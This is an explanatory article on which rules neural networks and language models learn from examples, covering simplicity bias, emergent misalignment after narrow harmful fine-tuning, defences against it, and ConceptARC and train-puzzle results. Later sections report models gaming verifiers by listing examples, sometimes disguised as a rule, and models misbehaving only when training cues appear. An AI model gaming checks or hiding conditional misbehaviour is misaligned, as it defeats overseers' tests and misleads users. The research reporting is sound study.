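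Mingard and colleagues also tested whether this bias explains why networks generalise. In networks with tanh units, the bias towards simple rules weakens when the starting weights come from a wider distribution. The researchers trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger bias did much better on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. Even under the weaker bias, the simplest rules were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average rule, but this was too little to offset the number of complex rules.

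*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the same work, cites an earlier comparison of training by gradient descent with random sampling. Gradient descent reached each fit about as often as random sampling would have, counting only samples that fit the examples. To a first approximation, its preference among fits therefore comes from the map. In the 2025 results, the strongly biased network most often reached a rule simpler than the target on the three targets that the researchers examined closely, which matters to a user with a particular rule in mind.

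### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A bias towards simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that fit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works except on polar bears, while shape almost always works but needs a more complicated boundary. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone.

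In one of Shah and colleagues' data sets, each case consisted of fifty numbers. The first was positive for one answer and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the two answers. Each of the other 49 also determined the answer, but its range was divided into five bands that alternated between the two answers. After training a network, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the numbers between test cases to see which ones it used. Shuffling the first number reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The result was the same even with 249 banded numbers instead of 49.

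The same happened with images. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, and a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. A user who wanted a vehicle classifier would have got a proxy rule, and testing on held-out images made in the same way would not have revealed it.

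The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another data set, the simple feature was right in only 95% of cases, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on test cases. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn those features. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help.

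All these data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is equally extreme elsewhere. Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer and one special data set. Morwani, Batra and colleagues rigorously defined the bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), because the earlier demonstrations had depended on data whose features were easy to define. Still, the results show that gradient training can produce a network that ignores a perfectly predictive feature and relies on a simpler, less accurate one.

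*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes the opposite preference for hard problems, which is to avoid simple rules. If a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a trivial rule that appears to solve it probably relies on a shortcut. One suggested check is to train a deliberately small network first and treat its success as a warning that the data may allow a shortcut. The check works only for someone who already knows the problem is hard, which can't be learned from the examples alone.

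### Harmful advice in one field

Developers train language models on a large body of general text, then fine-tune them by training them further on examples of the behaviour they want. During fine-tuning, the bias depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the parameter-function map. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In the terms used here, "write insecure code" and "do harm" both fit the examples, and the models learned the second, over-broad rule.

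Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each size separately on data sets covering code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 of the 6,000 examples in each. Every example paired an ordinary request with a subtly harmful answer. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had another language model grade the replies. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the smaller model's replies were coherent and harmful. Fine-tuning raised this to 4% with the code data, 20% with medicine, 25% with law and 26% with security. The larger model's figures after fine-tuning were 4%, 35%, 41% and 41%, in the same order.

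These data sets are large but narrow. Thousands of bad medical answers show a model how to answer medical questions but leave open how to answer questions about money.

The size principle, which favours the smallest set that contains all the examples, does not normally help here, because fine-tuning scores only the probability of each answer given its question. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) state in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that their training loss leaves out the prompt text. If the rule were "give harmful advice on anything", it would be a strange coincidence that all 5,400 questions were medical, but that coincidence does not affect a loss of this kind. The narrow and broad rules can predict the medical answers equally well, in which case they have the same likelihood and the inductive bias determines which one the model learns.

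The effect does not need thousands of examples either. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during its training. They used 1,000 pairs of replies from one field, either medicine or finance, and marked the harmful reply in each pair as the better one. Before fine-tuning, one model, built on Llama, ranked the sound reply higher in all 799 test pairs. After training on medicine, it favoured the harmful reply in 86% of the pairs from other fields, and after training on finance, it did so in 97%.

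As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, with the politer reply in each pair marked as better. The resulting model favoured the harmful reply in about 10% of test pairs. It still scored sound replies higher on average, but the training had cut the average gap between sound and harmful replies from 37 points to 3. The harmful training lowered the model's score on a standard benchmark for reward models by only about five points, and the model still outscored an unmodified rival. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily have missed the change.

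### Why the broad fit comes more easily

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, investigated why training ends at the broad rule. As Puri and Prakash summarise the work, the narrow rule exists and a model can learn it, but only with the help of a KL penalty. This is a term in the loss that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the original model. (It can also be read as a prior.)

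Soligo and colleagues found the broad fit more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. For the same norm of weight change, which is roughly how far fine-tuning moved the weights, the broad fit had the lower loss. It also degraded less when both fits were disturbed. Kaczér and colleagues add that the narrow fit does not last, because the harm spreads after a little further training without the penalty.

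Both properties affect which fit gradient descent reaches. It moves in small steps from the original weights, so it tends to reach a nearby fit before a more distant one. Its steps are also noisy, because each uses only a small batch of examples, and the noise can move the model off a fragile fit. The reversion matters most in practice, because a developer who uses the penalty to reach the narrow rule cannot assume that ordinary training will then leave the model there.

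Earlier work suggests why the broad rule should take a smaller change. Puri and Prakash describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different narrow data sets and found a shared direction in their activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Adding that direction made a model broadly harmful, and removing it suppressed the harm. If the model already has a component for harmful behaviour in general, the broad rule only requires fine-tuning to strengthen it, while the narrow rule also requires a condition that restricts the harm to medicine. The broad rule would then be the simpler change to the model, even though it covers far more topics. The measurements are consistent with this interpretation but do not prove it.

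Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful fit without using a penalty. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice, varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. The few differences they found shrank as they sampled more answers, as chance differences would. In most of their experiments, broad harm increased as the training loss fell. They acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same fit, so the experiment shows only that changing the schedule was not enough to reach a less harmful one.

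They also offer a partial explanation that does not involve a general rule for harm. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the training questions, and the change carries over to other questions with similar internal representations, more strongly the greater the overlap. They found that fine-tuning shifted the representations of training and test questions in similar directions. At the last token of each question, the shifts were more alike for questions whose representations had overlapped more beforehand. Representations from before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in harm between questions afterwards.

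This account explains the uneven damage better than a single switch for harm does. Puri and Prakash tested their reward models on reply pairs for the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used. The models favoured the harmful reply in 69% and 90% of the pairs for a question about a husband, which resembles a request for advice. The rates were 0% and 3% for a question about historical figures. But overlap alone does not explain why the narrow fit is less efficient and less stable when a penalty produces it. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence for overlap is so far correlational.

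Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself, which can erode earlier safety training whatever the examples contain. Zhang and colleagues found some broad harm even after training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum, though less than after the most downvoted ones. In the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, training on harmless code answers raised the smaller model's rate of harmful replies from 0.08% to 1.3%, about a third of the rate after insecure code. Harmless legal, medical and security answers left it at 0.3% or less. Erosion could therefore explain a good part of the small effect from code, but very little of the large effects from advice.

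### What it costs to keep the lesson narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared five types of defence that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. A good defence should stop harmful behaviour from spreading to other fields but still let the model learn from the customer's data. To test the second requirement, they checked whether the model still learned the harmful behaviour in the field its training data covered, as a stand-in for any narrow lesson. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over the four data sets.

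| Defence | General questions, 7B | Own field, 7B | General questions, 32B | Own field, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

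The KL penalty stopped most of the spread, but it also roughly halved what the models learned in their own field. The researchers computed it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it opposed the lesson directly. They also set the smaller model an algebra task in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three swapped versions; with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The cost does not appear on every unfamiliar task, however. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. (A different penalty, on changes to the model's internal activations, did almost nothing to stop the harm.)

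A persona vector is a direction that separates the activations of a model told to be evil from those of one told to be helpful. The defence adds this vector during training, so that the weights shift less in that direction, and removes it when the model is in use. It stopped the spread best, but it kept the larger model from learning much in three of the four fields, and in medicine the rate of harmful answers fell from 64% to 3%. It did worst in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Training normally raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but with the vector at the strength used in the main tests, accuracy fell to 38%.

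Inoculation prompting instructs the model during training to be "an evil, malicious assistant", so that harmful answers follow from the instruction and require less change to the model. It did not interfere with the mathematics training, but it prevented well under half of the spread in the smaller model.

The remaining defence mixes harmless examples from other topics into the training data. With 5% extra data chosen at random, the models learned their own field almost as well as before, and most of the spread disappeared. After medical training, however, 11% of the larger model's replies to general questions were still harmful. More random data reduced the harm further but made the smaller model's replies less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore selected examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, and removed refusals.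 They consider this the best method overall. Its advantage is clear for the smaller model but slight for the larger one at 5%, where random data did a little better on law and security. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the selection method requires the developer to already have some misaligned models.

A defence may also achieve less than its success on general questions suggests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common defences, including inoculation prompts and training on harmless data after the harmful data. Models treated this way can behave well on standard test questions but misbehave broadly when a question contains cues from the original training context. These models still follow the over-broad rule when the cues are present, and have not learned the narrow one. For example, a model trained on insecure code might pass the usual tests but still give harmful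 health advice when the question is laid out like code.

### When training memorises instead

A large network also has room for a lookup rule, and sometimes training ends there. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a condition for choosing between a simple fit with a higher loss and a complex fit with a lower one. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. With *n* examples, the simple fit has the greater weight as long as

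n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

Here Δλ is the extra complexity of the complex fit, and Δℓ is how much lower its loss is per example. Complexity in this sense is low when many nearby weight settings do almost equally well. If the complex fit has 5 units of extra complexity and its loss is 0.01 lower per example, the simple fit is favoured until there are about 4,170 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry mainly that a simple proxy will beat a complex intended rule while examples are few. The same condition applies when the complex fit is memorised. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to solve regression problems given in the prompt. The networks first approached a general solution, then, with more training, moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. Training steps seem to have played the role that the number of examples, *n*,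 plays in the formula. This is an analogy, since the formula describes Bayesian inference with many examples, and gradient descent on a few may behave differently.

If the broad rule predicts the harmful medical answers as well as the narrow rule does, Δℓ is zero, and adding more medical examples will never favour the narrow rule. Mixing in harmless examples from other fields helps because the broad rule gets them wrong, which makes Δℓ positive. Over-broad learning is therefore most likely when the model already has a general feature that accounts for the answers and the examples include no case where that feature fails.

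Memorising becomes likely when every simple rule gets some examples wrong and training continues until the network fits those too. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the unreliable simple feature seem to have relied on that feature and memorised the exceptions. The feature could account for only about 95% of the answers, yet the networks got between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples right. They got only about 95% of new cases right, so whatever they had learned about the exceptions applied only to the training examples.

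## Which rule a language model takes from examples in its prompt

In-context learning leaves a model's weights fixed and only adds the examples to the text the model continues, so whatever makes the model prefer one fitting rule over another has to come from its earlier training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge the model acquired in that training.

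*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who in 2021 interpreted in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the model behaves as if it were inferring which concept behind its training text produced the prompt. The prior then depends on the make-up of that text, as it did for the small networks that Deora and colleagues trained. A rule that hardly ever occurred in the text starts with almost no weight, however simple it is.

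*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists several preferences that earlier researchers had found and that have nothing to do with rules. Models tend to favour the answer that occurs most often in the examples, the answer that occurs last, and words that are common in general. They also sometimes copy wording from the examples instead of learning the task. An experiment on how models choose between rules has to control for these tendencies.

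### Two features, one set of labels

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. Each prompt contained sixteen examples, eight with each label. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 praised a film and every review labelled 0 complained about a restaurant, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject of the review. The two rules gave different answers on the test reviews. For example, if a review praised a restaurant, a model using the opinion rule would answer 1 and a model using the subject rule would answer 0.

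For each pair of features, Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items and three random sets of examples. They shuffled the examples and adjusted the answer probabilities to cancel any general preference for one label. They ran the tests in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, so the results describe older models. Davinci was a plain text predictor, while OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. The table shows how often the answers followed the usual feature for each task, averaged over competing features such as length, punctuation and shared words. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

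| Task | Usual feature | Davinci | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | Positive or negative opinion | 89% | 97% |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | 46% | 46% |
| Sentence pairs | Whether the first implies the second | 32% | 66% |
| Questions about a passage | Whether the answer is yes or no | 38% | 73% |

Davinci and text-davinci-002 both usually labelled reviews by the opinion expressed. On sentence pairs and questions, Davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether all the words of one text also appear in the other, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the meaning. Both models got the same kind of prompt, so the difference must come from their training. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks.

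A preference for the usual feature helps users who want the usual task but hinders other users. If a user had wanted to sort reviews by subject, text-davinci-002 would have followed the opinion, for her a proxy rule, on 92% of the test reviews. Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering the model towards the less usual feature: adding an instruction that described the feature, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", giving a reason after each example, and replacing half of the examples with ones that contradicted the opinion rule. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the feature the user wanted.

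| Wanted feature | No help | Instruction | Label words | Reasons | Contradicting examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the review | 8% | 99% | >99% | 74% | 99% |
| Length | 1% | 19% | 72% | 57% | 24% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Final punctuation mark | 1% | 15% | 3% | 50% | 2% |

In the last column, eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the opinion rule, yet when the user wanted punctuation the model still followed the opinion 98% of the time. For a Bayesian learner that allows for one wrong label in five, those eight examples would multiply the odds in favour of punctuation by 4<sup>8</sup>, or about 65,000. Either the model's prior favoured the opinion rule by more than that, or the model did not use the labels as such a learner would. Si and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that in-context learning may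 work partly by recognising a familiar task, and less by learning how the answers depend on the inputs. They also suspect that models have trouble recognising some features unrelated to meaning.

Across all four tasks, an instruction or meaningful label words moved text-davinci-002 about 24 points towards the less usual feature, slightly more than the 21 points from eight contradicting examples. Instructions had no effect on davinci, but label words moved it by 16 points.

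No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly on models from 2025 or 2026, though some recent work comes close. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) sorted examples into an ambiguous pool, which several rules could explain, and an identifying pool, which pointed to one. It then built prompts with two, four or eight examples from a single pool. Two models, with 235 billion and 30 billion weights, were more accurate with identifying examples, and the gap generally widened with more examples, as one would expect from the counting argument. But accuracy alone does not show which other rule the models followed.

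*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a model processes arithmetic examples with a hidden operator, such as addition, when one example has been corrupted so that it points to a different operator. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the operator from the model's activations, and found both the correct and the misleading operator in the middle layers. The model could still fail to settle on the correct one by the end.

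### One number or several

In the number game, which Tenenbaum described in 1999, a player sees a few members of an unknown set of numbers and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of one to four numbers and compared its judgements with published human ones. Given three numbers, people and the model both generally picked out a mathematical rule. Given one number, people also accepted nearby numbers or, after seeing 15 for example, multiples of five, but the model accepted little beyond the number itself, which amounts to a lookup rule.

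Bazigaran and Sohn then compared the judgements with several versions of a Bayesian learner. The version closest to o1-mini had no prior and chose the set with the highest likelihood, which is the smallest available set that contains all the examples. For a single example, that set contains only the example itself, which amounts to a lookup rule. The learner could choose only among mathematical rules and unbroken ranges, so it could not list several examples that lay far apart. The smallest set available was then often a general mathematical rule.

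o1-mini matched this learner only approximately. The average divergence between them was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. People diverged from this learner by 0.66 on average, and from the best version with a prior by 0.30. The experimenters also asked for direct yes/no answers, and three other models behaved less systematically than o1-mini.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments, some on concept learning, on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 in *CogGym*. Overall, larger and newer models matched human judgements more closely. On text experiments, the best squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants.

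### Right answers from unintended rules

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer the rule from the models' answers or activations. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked the models to state the rule. They used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to transform a test grid in the same way. The collection has 480 test grids, thirty for each of sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside".

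OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each returned a grid and a rule in words. Beger and colleagues sorted these rules by hand, along with unpublished rules from the people who took part in the 2023 study. A rule counted as intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, as unintended if it worked on the demonstrations but relied on something else, and as incorrect if it failed on the demonstrations. Four annotators independently classified a sample of the rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them. The table covers results on the text version of the puzzles when the models could use Python tools.

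| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns show shares of the correct grids. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Of these rules, only the unintended ones fit the examples. When an incorrect rule comes with a correct grid, either the rule happened to work on the test grid or the solver did not follow it.

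The human figure is the least certain because, for about 19% of the correct grids people produced, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human total would be 26%, nearly level with o3 and Gemini. If they are excluded, it is 9%. The comparison covers only correct grids because the 2023 study didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong.

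A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model classified new cases as well as people did on simple logical rules, but the rules it stated were not guaranteed to agree with its classifications. Beger and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch and found that the stated rule described the model's grid in more than 90% of cases. The stated rules are therefore good evidence about the answers, but the model could still have reached a grid in some other way and then composed a rule to match it.

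The models often gave different rules for the same puzzle in different runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times without tools, the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, but the rule for a given grid fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

### Sorting shapes by colour code

In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. The assignment is arbitrary, but digits have an order that colours lack.

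In one puzzle the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the demonstrations but produced a wrong test grid. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a demonstration contains three shapes of equal size, with red (code 2) at the top, yellow (4) in the middle and green (3) at the bottom. Both rules remove red and green, because they are the top and bottom shapes and also have the lowest codes. If the test grid has the same shapes with yellow at the top, red in the middle and green at the bottom, the intended rule leaves red, but Gemini's rule leaves yellow.

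Claude was luckier on a puzzle that asks for the colour in the middle. It got the right answer by listing the colour codes that occur least often and returning the second smallest. On a benchmark that scores only the grid, this answer would have counted as evidence that Claude understood the concept of a middle.

People might also have used numerical patterns if they had received digits instead of pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. When they gave the models pictures, o3's accuracy fell from 76% to 29%. It still got about 140 grids right, but 30% of those rested on unintended or incorrect rules, about the same share as with digits. So the digits cannot explain all of the difference between o3 and people. The comparison is rough, because o3 solved far fewer puzzles from pictures, and a misread picture can look like a strange rule.

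Many unintended rules had nothing to do with colour codes. In one puzzle, where the solver has to find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This proxy rule would have passed all three of the puzzle's tests. In another puzzle, o3 described each demonstration separately instead of finding a rule that covered them all. This comes close to a lookup rule, which models can also produce when their only goal is to satisfy a checker. Across the sixteen concepts, an average of 30% of the models' fitting rules were unintended, but for overlapping shapes the figure was 71%. Few of the rules for those puzzles mentioned depth. The models seem to have lacked a ready concept of one thing lying on top of another, so they used other rules that fit.

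In a smaller test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, the older benchmark that ConceptARC is modelled on, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, accuracy fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on such puzzles has overfitted the model to the digits. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model lost useful numerical shortcuts or simply handles unfamiliar symbols less well.

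### What ten tests reveal

The percentages that Beger and colleagues report imply that, over all 480 grids, o3 gave about 137 unintended rules, about 76 of them with the right grid. A check on one test grid therefore missed more than half of o3's unintended rules. The same check missed about 57 of 105 for Gemini and about 25 of 70 for Claude.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter test possible with a generator that builds each puzzle as a small program, which can produce as many examples as needed. The resulting data set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new puzzles for each of the sixteen concepts, with three examples and ten tests per puzzle. Of eight reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the tests right on average. It solved at least one test on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%.

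If the model had either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or got nothing right, it would have solved all ten tests on 63.5% of the puzzles. If it had instead had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each test, it would have solved all ten on about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two, and on 70% of the puzzles the model got some tests right and others wrong. With a single test per puzzle, whether each of those puzzles counted as solved would have depended on which grid was used.

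A rule that agrees with the intended one on half of all grids has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten. A rule that disagrees on just one grid in ten still has a 35% chance of passing all ten tests. If a proxy rule agrees with the intended one on every grid the program can draw, no number of tests can distinguish the two.

A model that solves only some of a puzzle's tests may still have the intended rule but slip in applying it, since a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong. It can also settle on different rules for different tests of the same puzzle, as the repeated runs by Beger and colleagues suggest. Mondorf and colleagues did not classify stated rules, so their scores cannot separate these causes. Faulty puzzles probably explain few of the mixed results. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% whose rule was inconsistent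 or whose examples were ambiguous, and between them the models solved all ten tests on 69% of the puzzles. "Unambiguous" here means that a human reviewer found only one sensible rule.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%), telling same from different (36%) and ordering (40%). Mondorf and colleagues also found that the model's middle-layer activations were more alike for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving a shape, than for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". Earlier training may have made operations easier for the model to pick out than the concepts the designers intended, but the researchers did not test whether the model relies on this grouping when it answers.

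Newer models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2, but neither Beger and colleagues nor Mondorf and colleagues examined the rules these models use. High accuracy does not show that a model uses the intended rules, since o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did and still gave unintended rules much more often.

Mondorf and colleagues also varied the number of examples used to train a network of about 18 million weights from scratch. Trained on the three examples from every puzzle, the network got 17.6% of the tests right and fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% of the same tests right and fully solved 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the reasoning models had solved with three. Gradient training may use extra examples differently than a prompted model does, so the gain may not carry over to prompting.

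## Listing the examples to satisfy a checker

Some language models just list the examples when a user asks for a rule. One source of this behaviour is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program called a verifier checks each of the model's answers and issues the reward. If the verifier tests an answer only on the examples in the question, a list of those examples gets the same reward as the intended rule and may be much easier for the model to produce.

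### How the reward works

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It traces the method's name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's program on a set of tests, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand. It typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

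In a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at each question. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

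Suppose the question asks for a rule that sorts ten labelled objects. One of the two passing attempts states the intended rule, and the other lists the ten labels. Both score +1.73. The reward has no term for description length either, so the list isn't penalised for being longer. On a hard question the model might find the rule once in fifty attempts, but it can write a list whenever it tries. Once lists start to appear, most of the reward goes to them, and training makes them more common.

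Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a faulty verifier depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But in an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Listing the examples is a trigger that works every time if the verifier checks only those examples.

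### Trains going east

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about several trains and their cars, such as the cars' colours, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. The instructions also say that the rule should capture the pattern in the trains' attributes.

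In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The lookup rule is that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that only runs the answer on these two trains accepts both rules.

The models' lists took two forms. On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini gave an open list: train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on up to train9. On another, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. This looks like a general rule, but each name belongs to one particular car, so the answer is still a list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured hiding the list. The answers alone cannot establish this, because the demand for a rule could by itself have led a model to write the same thing.

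Helff and colleagues detect both forms by renaming the objects and rechecking the same answer. In the illustration, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while colours and all other attributes stay the same. The red-car rule still sorts the renamed trains correctly, but the list fails because it mentions train0, and no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test uses only the model's answer, so they could apply it to commercial models whose weights and reasoning they could not inspect.

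Each model received 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows how many shortcuts each model produced and how it did in the hardest tier. The last column adds the shortcuts to the right rules, giving the score under the original check.

| Model | Lists: basic | Lists: easy | Lists: medium | Lists: hard | Right rule, hard | Passed original check, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
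| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Under the original check, GPT-5 nano would have come first in the hardest tier and GPT-5 third. Renaming the objects reverses that order. Of the 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a correct rule on only about seven, and it listed the trains on 184.

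Difficulty alone does not produce lists. GPT-5 failed to find the rule on about 125 of the hardest puzzles but gave a list on only one. GPT-4o failed on nearly all of them and never gave a list. GPT-5 mini, set to high effort (how much the model reasons before it answers), failed on about 140 and gave a list on 59. Raising the effort from low to high led GPT-5 mini to give many more lists. Helff and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chance to find an answer that exploits the verifier. The higher setting also raised GPT-5 mini's share of right rules in the hardest tier from 8% to 44%.

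### Whether the training is to blame

Comparing finished models cannot show what caused the lists, so Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy got its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed check.

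Helff and colleagues tracked both rewards for the first copy, although only the original check affected training. The two rewards rose together until about step 250, when the one from the renamed check levelled off while the one from the original check kept climbing. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that training with a check like the original can lead a model to list the examples, though the experiment had only one run per reward and used a fairly small model.

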